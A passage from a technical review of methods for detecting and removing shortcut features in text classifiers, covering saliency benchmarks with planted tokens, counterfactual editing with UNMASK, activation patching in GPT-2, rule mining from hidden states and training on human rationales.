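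The reply shows that the information exists, but an auditor could rarely use it this way. The second classifier had learned from 70 models with the same planted signal, so the signal was unknown only in that nobody had described it. An auditor with one suspicious model and no idea what is wrong with it cannot create those training examples. The two papers are therefore compatible. Both study only images, and highlighted words may be easier to interpret than highlighted pixels.

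### Tests with shortcuts planted in text

Saliency maps for text have the advantage of highlighting readable words, but which word stands out can depend on the method. Bastings and colleagues show four saliency maps for one BERT prediction about a film review that mentions "eastwood". One method gave the name the highest score in the text, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names could have found evidence for or against that suspicion.

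To find out which methods work, they planted shortcuts in three datasets: short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The shortcuts used artificial tokens and had three forms:

- With a single token, one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- With a token in context, the same tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present.
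- With an ordered pair, both tokens are present and the one that comes first determines the label.

The researchers copied examples from each dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions, and set the labels to match, which made each training set 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither token alone would predict the label.

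They then checked that the classifiers used the shortcuts. On test texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens, these classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed. This check establishes which words a faithful map should highlight.

The main measure is precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method ranks at the top. If a shortcut has two tokens and a map ranks only one of them in its top two, the map's precision is 0.5. The table averages the paper's results over the three datasets. For integrated gradients and LIME, it uses one of the better settings for each model. The LSTM is a recurrent network.

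| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT, gradient-times-input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM, gradient-times-input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
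| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Gradient length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a token's gradient. Some researchers had considered it unsuitable because it ignores whether a token supports the label or counts against it. It was nearly perfect at ranking the planted tokens highest for BERT, but it was the worst of the four methods for the LSTM. On toxic comments with the token-in-context shortcut, a reader would have had to go through an average of 26 tokens in the LSTM's rankings to find both planted tokens. For BERT, both were usually in the top two.

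Small choices in the calculation also affect precision. Averaging the numbers in the gradient, which lets positive and negative values cancel out, reduced BERT's precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. For integrated gradients on the long reviews, BERT's precision with a single token was 0.99 with one baseline and 0.28 with another. Using 1,000 points instead of 100 made little difference.

Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers have direct connections that skip intermediate steps. Gradient-times-input may also have done so badly because it estimates how the output changes when a token's embedding gets slightly larger or smaller. BERT rescales each token's representation before its first layer, so that change in size may have almost no effect, even for a token that decides the label.

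LIME's results also support the concern about unfamiliar fragments. Its precision on the token-in-context shortcut in short reviews was 0.88 when it replaced words with BERT's unknown-word token, but 0.62 when it used the mask token. The researchers point out that the classifier had seen the unknown-word token during fine-tuning but not the mask token.

Saliency maps can therefore find shortcuts when the shortcut consists of one or two words, the auditor looks at texts that contain them, and somebody has already tested the method on the same kind of model. Even then, the scores come from a single training run with tokens that always determined the label. In relation classification, a high rank for the arguments would not reveal a shortcut, because a careful classifier should rank them highly too.

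### Actor names in film reviews

A test with real names comes closer to relation classification. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. Reviews containing either name made up 0.3% of the training set. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the "negative" actor's name. On negative reviews, it fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" actor's name.

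A shortcut this rare is easy to overlook. If an auditor examined saliency maps for 100 random training reviews, the chance of seeing neither name would be

$$0.997^{100} \approx 0.74$$

Even a perfect method would then reveal nothing in about three out of four such audits. Adebayo and colleagues studied the image version of this problem, using images without the planted tag.

Eshuijs and colleagues compared LIME, integrated gradients and a new method based on GPT-2's attention heads, the parts of each attention layer that move information between tokens. They found a few heads in the later layers that focused on the actor's name and pushed the prediction toward one label. For each token, their method multiplies the attention from such heads by how strongly the copied information favours a label, and adds up the results. It needs one run of the model, while LIME used 3,000.

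The test measured whether each method scored the planted actor's name higher than a random name in the same reviews. LIME and the new method separated the two names better than integrated gradients did. The new method also left a wider gap between the two names' scores, which helps when the right threshold is unknown.

This is easier than finding an unknown shortcut, because the researchers already knew which words to compare. They also warn that their method could mislead when GPT-2 processes a sentence properly. The model may collect information from the whole sentence at the final full stop, which would then get a high score even though it has no importance of its own.

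### Calibration error and shortcuts

A developer might hope that a classifier's confidence would give a warning where its explanations do not. Calibration measures whether confidence matches accuracy, so that answers given with a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ predictions into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gaps:

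$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

A shortcut need not increase calibration error. Suppose a classifier labels relations from the arguments alone, is right for 90% of held-out sentences, and always has a confidence of 0.9. Its calibration error is zero. On a challenge set where the arguments always suggest the wrong label, its accuracy would be zero and its calibration error 0.9. The classifier's low calibration error on held-out data, like its high accuracy, depends on the shortcut continuing to work.

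In *The Reliability Paradox* (2025), Bihani and Rayz tested five pretrained models on eight classification datasets. They counted a prediction as using a shortcut if one of its three highest-scoring tokens was also among the 5% of tokens most strongly associated with the predicted label. On AG News, a dataset of news topics, all five models had a calibration error of about 0.01, but 92% to 97% of their predictions counted as using a shortcut.

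They also conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their results support this less well. On TREC, a dataset of questions, BERT had both the highest share of shortcut predictions (97%) and by far the highest calibration error (0.39). Some of the calibration errors on two-label tasks are also hard to believe. DeBERTa has an F1 score of about 0.95 on SST-2 and a calibration error of 0.47. With two labels, confidence in the chosen one is never below 0.5, so the model's confidence would have to be barely above 0.5 for nearly every answer it got right.

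The definition of a shortcut is also so broad that it includes "awesome" in a positive review and "minister" in world news, both of which are reasonable evidence for the label. Bihani and Rayz scored the tokens using integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. When Bastings and colleagues tested that baseline on BERT, it ranked a single planted token first in only 29% to 59% of texts, although the two studies converted the gradients into scores differently. The AG News result therefore shows that a well-calibrated model can rely heavily on a few predictive words, but it doesn't show how many of those words are spurious.

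## Confirming a suspected shortcut by intervention

A word may be a shortcut if people did not need it to classify the text or if it scores high on a saliency map. Neither sign shows how the word affects the classifier's predictions on complete texts. To measure this effect by intervention, the researcher changes the suspected feature, keeps the rest of the text as fixed as possible, and records how much the probability of a label changes.

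Suppose we suspect that a relation classifier uses the word "wife" as a shortcut for predicting family relations. The sentence "His wife and one of my friends are coworkers" expresses a business relation, and replacing "wife" with "neighbour" doesn't change that. If the edit lowers the classifier's probability for "family" from 0.60 to 0.15, that is a drop of 45 percentage points. "Neighbour" has associations of its own, so one edit proves little. A similar average drop over a hundred varied sentences would be hard to explain unless the classifier used "wife".

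A counterfactual edit like this one keeps the correct label, so a good classifier's output should barely change. If it changes substantially, the classifier may depend on a feature the task does not justify. The rewritten contexts that Klöser and colleagues tested on ACE 05 changed the correct label, so a good classifier had to change its prediction, and one that did not may have failed to use the evidence.

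### How UNMASK tests a pattern

Ravuru and Srivastava automated label-preserving edits in a procedure called UNMASK and applied it to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on MNLI. GPT-4o used 5,000 training examples, balanced across the labels, to propose surface patterns, each with a code test. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each test matched its pattern's description, and GPT-4o rewrote the tests that didn't. The researchers then discarded faulty and near-duplicate patterns, leaving 172 of the 625 candidates.

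The next step is to check whether a pattern is linked to a label in the data. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a link at least as strong as the observed one if the labels were assigned to the texts at random. Suppose 4 of 12 texts contain a pattern, and only those 4 are labeled as contradictions. There are 495 ways to choose 4 texts from 12, so the probability is 1/495, or about 0.002. The test remains accurate for rare patterns, where the usual approximations are inaccurate.

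Ravuru and Srivastava ran the test on 70% of the examples and corrected for the number of tests. They kept a pattern only if the link was significant again in the other 30% and its odds ratio was at least 1.5 in both sets. They then merged patterns that tended to occur together and selected the ten with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision.

A screening step uses texts that contain the pattern but whose correct label is not the one linked to it. A classifier that relies on the pattern should wrongly predict the linked label more often on these texts than on texts without the pattern. All ten patterns passed this screening for both classifiers. Passing does not prove that a classifier relies on the pattern, because something else in those texts might cause the errors.

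GPT-4o then rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code that detects the pattern checks that it is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label by classifying the new text without seeing the intended label. If either check fails, GPT-4o receives feedback and tries again. In one example, the premise says that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis says that neither may, "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o deleted the word "all" twice from the premise and changed the hypothesis to say that the temples cannot use the form because the style is unknown. The two sentences still contradict each other, but they no longer contrast "all" with "no".

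Finally, the program compares each text with its own edited version. If $y$ is the label linked to the pattern, $x_j$ an original text and $x_j^{\text{cf}}$ its edited version, the mean shift over $n$ pairs is

$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(P(y \mid x_j^{\text{cf}}) - P(y \mid x_j)\right)$$

Comparing each text before and after the intervention removes the variation between easy and hard examples. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as used if the probability fell by more than 3 points on average and a paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.01.

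### Results on MNLI

The table lists the ten patterns. The shifts are averages over three training runs and appear to be BERT's.

| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Mean shift (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
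| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Word like "never" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There" or "is" in premise, "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
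| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

(The paper's introduction gives the odds ratio of 2.86 for "never" alone, but the pattern covers 21 negations.)

Some of BERT's nine confirmed patterns are closely related, so they don't count as nine separate shortcuts: three measure word overlap, five involve negation or absolute words, and one measures length. Many texts contain several patterns, and by default GPT-4o removed them together. The edit to the Nepal example, for instance, removed four contradiction patterns at once, including plain negation. As Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge, each shift is therefore an upper limit on what that pattern contributes by itself.

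The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both classifiers, which the paper takes as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. The principle is right, but this example is weak support for it. By the paper's figures, the odds ratio of 10.01 is based on about six of the 1,500 texts in the replication set. BERT's average shift was −7.4 points, slightly larger than for two of the patterns that passed. With only 27 pairs and so much variation between them, the pattern would have needed a shift of roughly 12 points to pass, and only two patterns in the table reached that. The experiment did not show that BERT uses this pattern, but it could easily have missed a real effect.

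The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence, because both classifiers received the same edited texts. When GPT-4o removed "there is" followed by "no", the probability BERT assigned to contradiction fell clearly, while RoBERTa's hardly changed.

Some of the edits may have changed the correct label. One reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept it, including 45 of the 50 for MNLI. The other five MNLI edits were borderline, such as changing "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of the edits really turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, a perfect classifier's probability of contradiction could fall by nearly 10 points on average, as much as many of the shifts in the table. But such label changes would probably have shifted RoBERTa's predictions too, so they are unlikely to explain BERT's shifts on the three patterns that only BERT used.

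Word overlap is hard to remove with small edits, because GPT-4o has to paraphrase one of the sentences to leave at most two shared words. People, too, may find an entailment harder to recognise in new words, and part of the 15-point shift may reflect this difficulty. But BERT very likely also uses overlap as a shortcut, since it fails on HANS, where word overlap gives the wrong answer.

### Sentiment words and insults

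Ravuru and Srivastava also tested BERT on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. The patterns that passed the statistical steps were lists of words such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". Five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB appeared in enough reviews to be tested. The average shifts were only −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 on IMDB, and BERT used none of the patterns by the study's criteria.

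They regard this as the correct result, since sentiment words express what the task measures. But the result does not show that BERT ignores these words. An edit that removes "superb" has to leave the review positive, so other praise must remain or take its place. IMDB reviews average 231 words and usually contain plenty of other evidence, so a classifier that counted favourable words would pass this test easily.

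On CivilComments, both classifiers counted as using all ten patterns. The largest shift came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Insults are as relevant to toxicity as praise is to sentiment, so listing them as shortcuts is odd. An intervention can establish that a classifier uses a feature, but not whether the task justifies that use.

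The case is much stronger for six of the other patterns, which were mentions of religious, racial or sexual identity. BERT's shifts for these ranged from 43 to 52 points. Some of that could come from insults removed in the same edit, so Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the test, removing only one pattern at a time. Nine of the ten patterns still passed for BERT, and the exception was a pattern for interjections.

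### Training without the confirmed patterns

Because each pattern is a piece of code, a program can sort the whole training set by it. Ravuru and Srivastava used this to train classifiers that rely less on the patterns. For MNLI, their best method was a variant of product of experts. A small model sees only which patterns are present, and training uses the combined prediction

$$P(l) \propto P_{\text{main}}(l)\, P_{\text{patterns}}(l)$$

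If the patterns the small model has learned already predict the correct label, the main classifier gains little by learning them too. The developer discards the small model after training. The variant also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label.

For CivilComments, deep feature reweighting worked best. It retrains only the last layer of the trained network, using, for each label, equal numbers of examples with and without each pattern. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy among the 16 combinations of identity and toxicity label.

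| Test | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, all pairs | 52.4 | 65.0 | 74.5 | 78.6 |
| HANS, word overlap misleads | 9.5 | 55.5 | 80.5 | 90.2 |
| HANS, unbroken stretch misleads | 1.4 | 19.3 | 30.2 | 39.8 |
| HANS, complete phrase misleads | 5.3 | 34.7 | 40.7 | 55.2 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 59.0 | 71.8 | 55.7 | 72.1 |

BERT gained 12.6 points on HANS and lost little on MNLI, but it still got most of the misleading pairs wrong in two of the three groups. The 55.5% for word overlap varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points. The CivilComments result is about as good as the 70.1% that earlier researchers reported for the same method with hand-labelled identity groups.

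Simpler ways of finding patterns came fairly close to UNMASK. A list of the single words most strongly linked to toxicity gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, or 68.2% after the same statistical checks. With product of experts, the word list did better than UNMASK's patterns (69.3% against 66.0%). UNMASK's version was more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identities, but training had weakened the link between identity and toxicity so much that the classifier missed more toxic comments about each of them.

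It is also unclear how much the edits contributed to these gains. BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 71.8% when training used only the nine patterns that passed the one-at-a-time test, and 70.7% when it used all ten. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and RoBERTa did not benefit from dropping the tenth pattern. Most of the improvement seems to come from finding useful patterns in the first place.

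A smaller shift after retraining does not prove that the shortcut is gone, either. In a check on BERT, apparently with the MNLI edits, deep feature reweighting, which reweights the last layer, reduced the average shift by 62%, and product of experts reduced it by 52%. But product of experts did much better on HANS, where deep feature reweighting brought no real gain. Shifts also shrink when a classifier becomes less certain about everything.

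UNMASK can find only patterns that someone can write as code. These include word lists, lengths and shared words, but not formal style or topic. For a relation classifier, the code could check for the word "wife" but would need another tool to recognise entity types.

### Other ways of testing text

Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, look for suspicious words by comparing datasets for the same task. A word that is important to a classifier's predictions on one dataset but not on another may reflect how the first dataset was made. The method needs no edits, but according to Ravuru and Srivastava, it assumes that at least one dataset lacks the spurious correlation, which is rarely true when researchers collect their data in similar ways. For instance, SNLI and MNLI both link negation to contradiction,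 so comparing them would not expose that shortcut. Eshuijs and colleagues add that the method scores words partly by BERT's attention weights, which can be misleading.

DISCO keeps a word sequence and replaces the text around it, which is the opposite of UNMASK's edit. In a hypothetical example from Zhang and colleagues, every training review of a book is positive and every training review of a film is negative. DISCO tests the words "this book" in neutral contexts such as "is on the table". If the prediction is nearly always positive, the words are enough to decide the label of an otherwise neutral text. UNMASK tests whether a text's prediction weakens without the pattern, so it can miss a phrase if the rest of the text is enough to produce the same label.

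Metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering, checks whether related inputs give consistent outputs. It needs no correct answer for the new input, only the expectation that a change of wording should not change the label. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, used attribution scores to choose an influential word and had a language model remove it or replace it with a weaker one. In other tests, the language model inserted a distracting word. They tested four classifiers on film reviews, news topics and software issue reports.

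Each new text had to pass two filters. An inference model estimated whether the old and new texts implied each other, and GPT-2 measured how much less natural the new wording was. When the program deleted the most influential word from SST-2 reviews, 17.6% of the new texts changed DistilBERT's prediction, but only 1.7% counted as verified failures after filtering.

Chen and Besenk report 2.3 times as many verified failures as with simpler edits, mostly because of better rewriting. When the language model removed or weakened a word chosen by its leave-one-out score, 4.6% of the new texts were verified failures, compared with 3.9% when the word was chosen at random. Simply deleting the influential word produced an average of 1.7%. The difference between 4.6% and 3.9% is some evidence that attribution scores help modestly in choosing an edit.

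People judged that 94.7% of the edits accepted by the inference filter kept the correct label. But the filter is lenient, requiring an entailment probability of only 0.08. One of the paper's examples changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". Its scores pass both filters, although most readers would say the sentiment had changed. Replacing "superb" with "good" does keep the label positive, but it weakens the evidence for that label, so a changed prediction may show that the classifier is fragile without showing that it uses a shortcut.

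### Swapping activations inside the network

Editing a text can show that a feature affects the prediction, but not how the network processes that feature. To study the processing, researchers can change the network's internal values, called activations, while it runs. Eshuijs and colleagues did this with GPT-2 classifiers trained on film reviews with actors' names deliberately inserted.

Swapping the names had already shown that the shortcut worked. The names also had an effect when they were rarer or less reliable than in the main experiment. The effect was noticeable when planted names appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews. When they appeared in 1%, the "positive" actor's name reduced accuracy on negative reviews to between 1% and 7%. When only 80% of the reviews with a rare planted name had the matching label, accuracy on reviews with the opposite label still fell by about 4%.

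To find the parts of the network responsible, the researchers used path patching, which needs three runs:

1. Run the model on a positive review that contains the "negative" actor's name.
2. Replace the name with a random one of the same length and gender, run the model again and store the activations.
3. Run the original review again, but replace the output of one component with its stored value from the second run.

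The measure is the difference between the scores for the two labels. Suppose the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative" is −1 with the planted name and +1 with the random name. If replacing the output of one attention head raises the difference from −1 to +0.4, that head accounts for 1.4 of the 2 points. Path patching also controls which later components receive the replacement, so it can separate a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through later components.

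Across 200 reviews, one head in the last of GPT-2's twelve layers had the largest direct effect, and two heads in the layer before had smaller effects. These are the heads that focus on the planted name. A second round of patching traced the information they used mainly to the feed-forward part of the first layer, which processes each token separately.

The researchers then tested whether this route was enough to produce the shortcut. They ran the model on reviews with random names but inserted the planted name's activations along the route. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the planted name was actually in the text, so the route reproduced a little over half of the effect. On negative reviews, where the planted name raises accuracy, it reproduced 69% of the effect.

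### Head-based Token Attribution

These findings led to Head-based Token Attribution, the method that separated planted from random names well in the tests of saliency methods. It first selects the heads whose output favours one label strongly. The score of token $i$ is then

$$\text{HTA}(i) = \sum_{(l,h)} A^{l,h}_{T,i} \cdot \text{LD}\left(x_i^{l-1} W^{l,h}_{VO}\right)$$

Here $l$ is the layer, $h$ is the head, and $A^{l,h}_{T,i}$ is the head's attention to token $i$ from the final position $T$, where the model predicts the label. The vector $x_i^{l-1}$ is the token's representation before that layer. Multiplying it by the matrix $W^{l,h}_{VO}$ gives the information the head would copy, and LD measures how much this favours one label over the other. If a head's attention to an actor's surname is 0.6 and the copied information favours "negative" by 4 points, the surname's score from that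 head has a size of 2.4. A word with an attention of 0.05 and a label difference of 1 scores 0.05.

In reviews without planted names, the method also picked out a likely natural shortcut. For a review ending in "4/10", it scored the "10" highest, while LIME and integrated gradients gave the rating little importance.

Eshuijs and colleagues then switched off the heads that the method had selected. The table shows accuracy in percent.

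| Reviews and actor's name | Heads on | Heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, original name | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Positive, "negative" actor | 62.9 | 81.4 |
| Negative, original name | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| Negative, "positive" actor | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The average drop in accuracy from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy with the original names barely changed. The drop almost disappeared for the "negative" actor but was still 11 points for the "positive" actor. This is strong evidence that the selected heads were responsible for most of the shortcut in this classifier.

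Switching off heads may work less well in other cases, because other heads can compensate. In models trained with fewer planted names, more components contributed to the shortcut, and the most important head no longer responded differently to planted and random names. A faint shortcut in ordinary data would probably be harder for a developer to isolate than one that researchers had planted.

### Decision rules from hidden states

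Patching explains one suspected feature in detail. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to summarise a fine-tuned classifier's decisions as a short rule, without first suspecting a particular feature. Their main experiments used a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned separately for each of six two-label tasks, including spam, sentiment, toxicity and sarcasm.

The program translates hidden states from the later layers into words. A matrix, estimated from unrelated text, approximates how each hidden state would affect the network's final state. The model's own output layer then turns the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary. A word counts as "on" for a text if it is among the top-scoring words at any position. The program keeps the words whose on-rate differs most between the classifier's two predictions, leaving out the names of the labels. Finally,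 it fits a rule to those predictions:

$$z = b + \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j c_j$$

Each $c_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is on and 0 otherwise, $w_j$ is the word's weight, and the sign of $z$ gives the label. In "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", "soooo" turned on the word "amazing", but "bad" and "worse" outweighed it, so the rule reproduced the classifier's negative label.

The rules matched 76.7% of the classifiers' decisions on average with a single word and 88.8% with 16 words. Rules based on 16 words that appear in the texts matched 71.7%. Only about a tenth of the activations came from a word in the text, so the names in a rule are labels for internal signals, not a list of the words that triggered them.

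A rule can agree with a classifier on most decisions without working the same way. When Gao and colleagues kept the same words but fitted the weights to the correct labels, the rules still matched 88.7% of the classifiers' decisions. Agreement on the classifiers' mistakes is more revealing. Rules fitted to the classifiers reproduced 66.2% of 281 errors, compared with 63.7% for rules fitted to the correct labels. The weights fitted to the classifiers therefore contain little that is specific to those classifiers, although the choice of words may contain more.

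Their deletion test is closer to an intervention. The researchers deleted the words that activated the rule's most influential signal, then compared the effect with deleting the same number of random words. The classifier's score moved in the predicted direction an average of 12.5 percentage points more often after the targeted deletions than after the random ones. In one toxic comment, the signal "hate" came from "dark" and "shameless", and deleting those two words reversed the classifier's decision.

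The main experiments did not plant any shortcuts, so it is unknown how reliably such rules would reveal one. If a rule for toxicity gave a large weight to "Muslim", an auditor would have good reason to investigate. But the signal might come from many different words, which the auditor would still have to find and edit.

### What each method needs

The methods differ in what an auditor must have before starting and in what a positive result can establish.

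| Method | What the auditor needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing human and model regions | Readers, and the classifier's outputs on fragments | The classifier settles on a label from words that people find insufficient |
| Removing a pattern from texts | A testable pattern, valid edits and the classifier's outputs | The pattern raises the label's probability in those texts |
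| Moving a pattern to neutral contexts | Frequent patterns in the training data and the classifier's outputs | The pattern can decide a balanced text |
| Patching activations | Access to the network, and texts that differ only in the suspected feature | Particular components carry the feature's effect |
| Fitting rules to hidden states | Access to the network and many of its predictions | A few internal signals predict most decisions |

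Comparing regions doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut in advance. Klöser and colleagues discovered how often the arguments were enough without first suspecting "wife" or any other word. The comparison also needs no rewritten sentences whose labels might have changed, and it works on a classifier that gives the auditor only labels and probabilities. But someone has to read many sentences piece by piece. UNMASK's language models cost less than ten dollars for a full run on MNLI, although a person still has to check a sample of the edits and decide which patterns the task justifies.

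Human readers also provide information that none of the interventions can. If readers consistently need the verb to classify a text, a classifier that doesn't need it is worth investigating, even if no one has noticed a suspicious pattern in the data. Removing patterns cannot reveal that a classifier has failed to learn from verbs in general.

Interventions are better at identifying which information in the words a classifier relies on affects its prediction. Suppose a comparison shows that a classifier predicts "employment" from "He" and "NBC Entertainment" alone. It might have learned something about NBC, or it might give the same answer for any person and company. Replacing NBC with an unfamiliar company would test the first possibility. To test the second, an auditor could take sentences in which a person rents an office from a company and replace the company with a private landlord.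 The relation is still a business one, so a large fall in the probability of "employment" would show that the classifier had been using the argument's type even though it was irrelevant to the relation.

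## Whether training on human rationales removes shortcuts

If a relation classifier settles on "employment" from "He" and "NBC Entertainment" while people need "worked", an obvious remedy is to train it until its words match theirs. A developer who has human rationales for the training texts can add a second term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D(a, h)$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $a$ is the distribution of the classifier's attention or attribution scores over the words, and $h$ is the human rationale written as a distribution over the same words. $D$ measures the distance between $a$ and $h$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that distance in the total loss.

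### What the extra term constrains

A rationale only separates marked words from unmarked ones, so the developer first has to turn it into numbers that add up to one. A common method gives marked words a 1 and unmarked words a 0, then applies the softmax function. For the review "I hate this movie", with only "hate" marked, the target is 0.475 for "hate" and 0.175 for each of the other words.

A marked word's target is always $e \approx 2.7$ times that of an unmarked word, however long the text is. If people mark 7.5% of the words, as in ERASER's film reviews, the marked words together have a target of

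$$\frac{0.075e}{0.075e + 0.925} \approx 0.18$$

A classifier that matched this target perfectly would still give 82% of its attention to words that nobody marked. Some versions of the loss are stricter. One penalises the total attention outside the rationale.

Even a strict version controls only the attention weights, not the information that the weights multiply. Suppose a classifier's score for "employment" is

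$$\alpha_{\text{worked}}\, v_{\text{worked}} + \alpha_{\text{NBC}}\, v_{\text{NBC}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention to a word and $v$ is how strongly its internal representation favours the label. Before the extra training, the weights are 0.2 for "worked" and 0.8 for "NBC", with $v_{\text{worked}} = 0$ and $v_{\text{NBC}} = 5$, so the score is 4. Training then swaps the two weights. The network can keep its score of 4 by raising $v_{\text{NBC}}$ to 20. It can also copy information about NBC into the representation of "worked" in an earlier layer, so that the verb's position now contributes $0.8 \times 5 = 4$. In both cases the attention matches the human rationale, but the label still depends on the company's name.

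A loss on gradient-based attribution scores is harder to satisfy while still relying on a shortcut, because gradients reflect the whole network. But the loss constrains gradients only at the training texts, where the gradient for a feature can be close to zero even if that feature determines the predicted label.

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) used several explanation methods to measure how much classifiers trained on human rationales rely on the annotated words. In one set of results, each kind of training did better on the score it had optimised. Classifiers trained through attention scored 76.0 by attention and 51.3 by gradient-times-input, while those trained through gradient-times-input scored 60.8 and 69.8. According to other explanation methods, the trained classifiers relied on the annotated words no more than ordinary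 classifiers did.

The method has another weakness in relation classification, because every human rationale includes the two arguments. A classifier that attends to "NBC Entertainment" therefore already matches much of the target. The extra term can shift some attention to "worked", but it doesn't penalise attention to the name.

### Random words as a control

Several earlier studies reported that training on rationales improved accuracy, especially on texts from new sources. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked whether the improvement came from the particular words humans chose. They trained BERT and a related model, DeBERTa, to classify sentiment, hate speech and stance (whether a text is for or against something). For comparison, they replaced each rationale with the same number of randomly chosen words, avoiding the words humans had marked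 where possible.

Training on rationales helped most when there were only 100 or 200 training examples, but training on random words often helped about as much. The researchers suspected that the extra term mainly adds noise, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its training data. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that memorising was the only way to lower the training loss. Ordinary BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. Models with the extra term did not converge, and the curves for human and random words looked similar.

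They also computed SHAP scores for 100 test texts per dataset (21 for the smallest) and measured the probability that a randomly chosen rationale word scores higher than a randomly chosen other word. This probability did not follow the one computed from attention. A model could learn to attend to the marked words without their SHAP scores rising relative to those of other words.

### Fewer errors from a planted shortcut

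The same researchers then planted a shortcut in film reviews. In a quarter, half or three quarters of 500 training reviews, they changed all sentence-ending punctuation to exclamation marks if the review was positive and to question marks if it was negative. They tested the models on reviews with the marks reversed and on unmodified reviews. The table shows macro F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over three training runs. The BERT results are for the version with mean squared error as the distance, and the DeBERTa results are for the version with mean absolute error. The paper examines these two versions most closely.

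| Model and training | Reversed: 25% | 50% | 75% | Unmodified: 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| BERT, human rationales | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| BERT, random words | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| DeBERTa, ordinary | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| DeBERTa, human rationales | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
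| DeBERTa, random words | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Here, human rationales worked better than random words as training targets. Herrewijnen and colleagues had kept the planted marks out of the random words, so the random targets can't have done worse by directing the model to the shortcut.

BERT still relied heavily on the shortcut. It never scored above 0.27 on the reversed reviews, where random guessing would score about 0.5. With 75% of the training reviews modified, rationales raised its score on unmodified reviews from 0.55 to 0.83 but left it at 0.01 on reversed ones. BERT had apparently learned to use the sentiment words when the punctuation gave no clue, but still followed the punctuation when it did.

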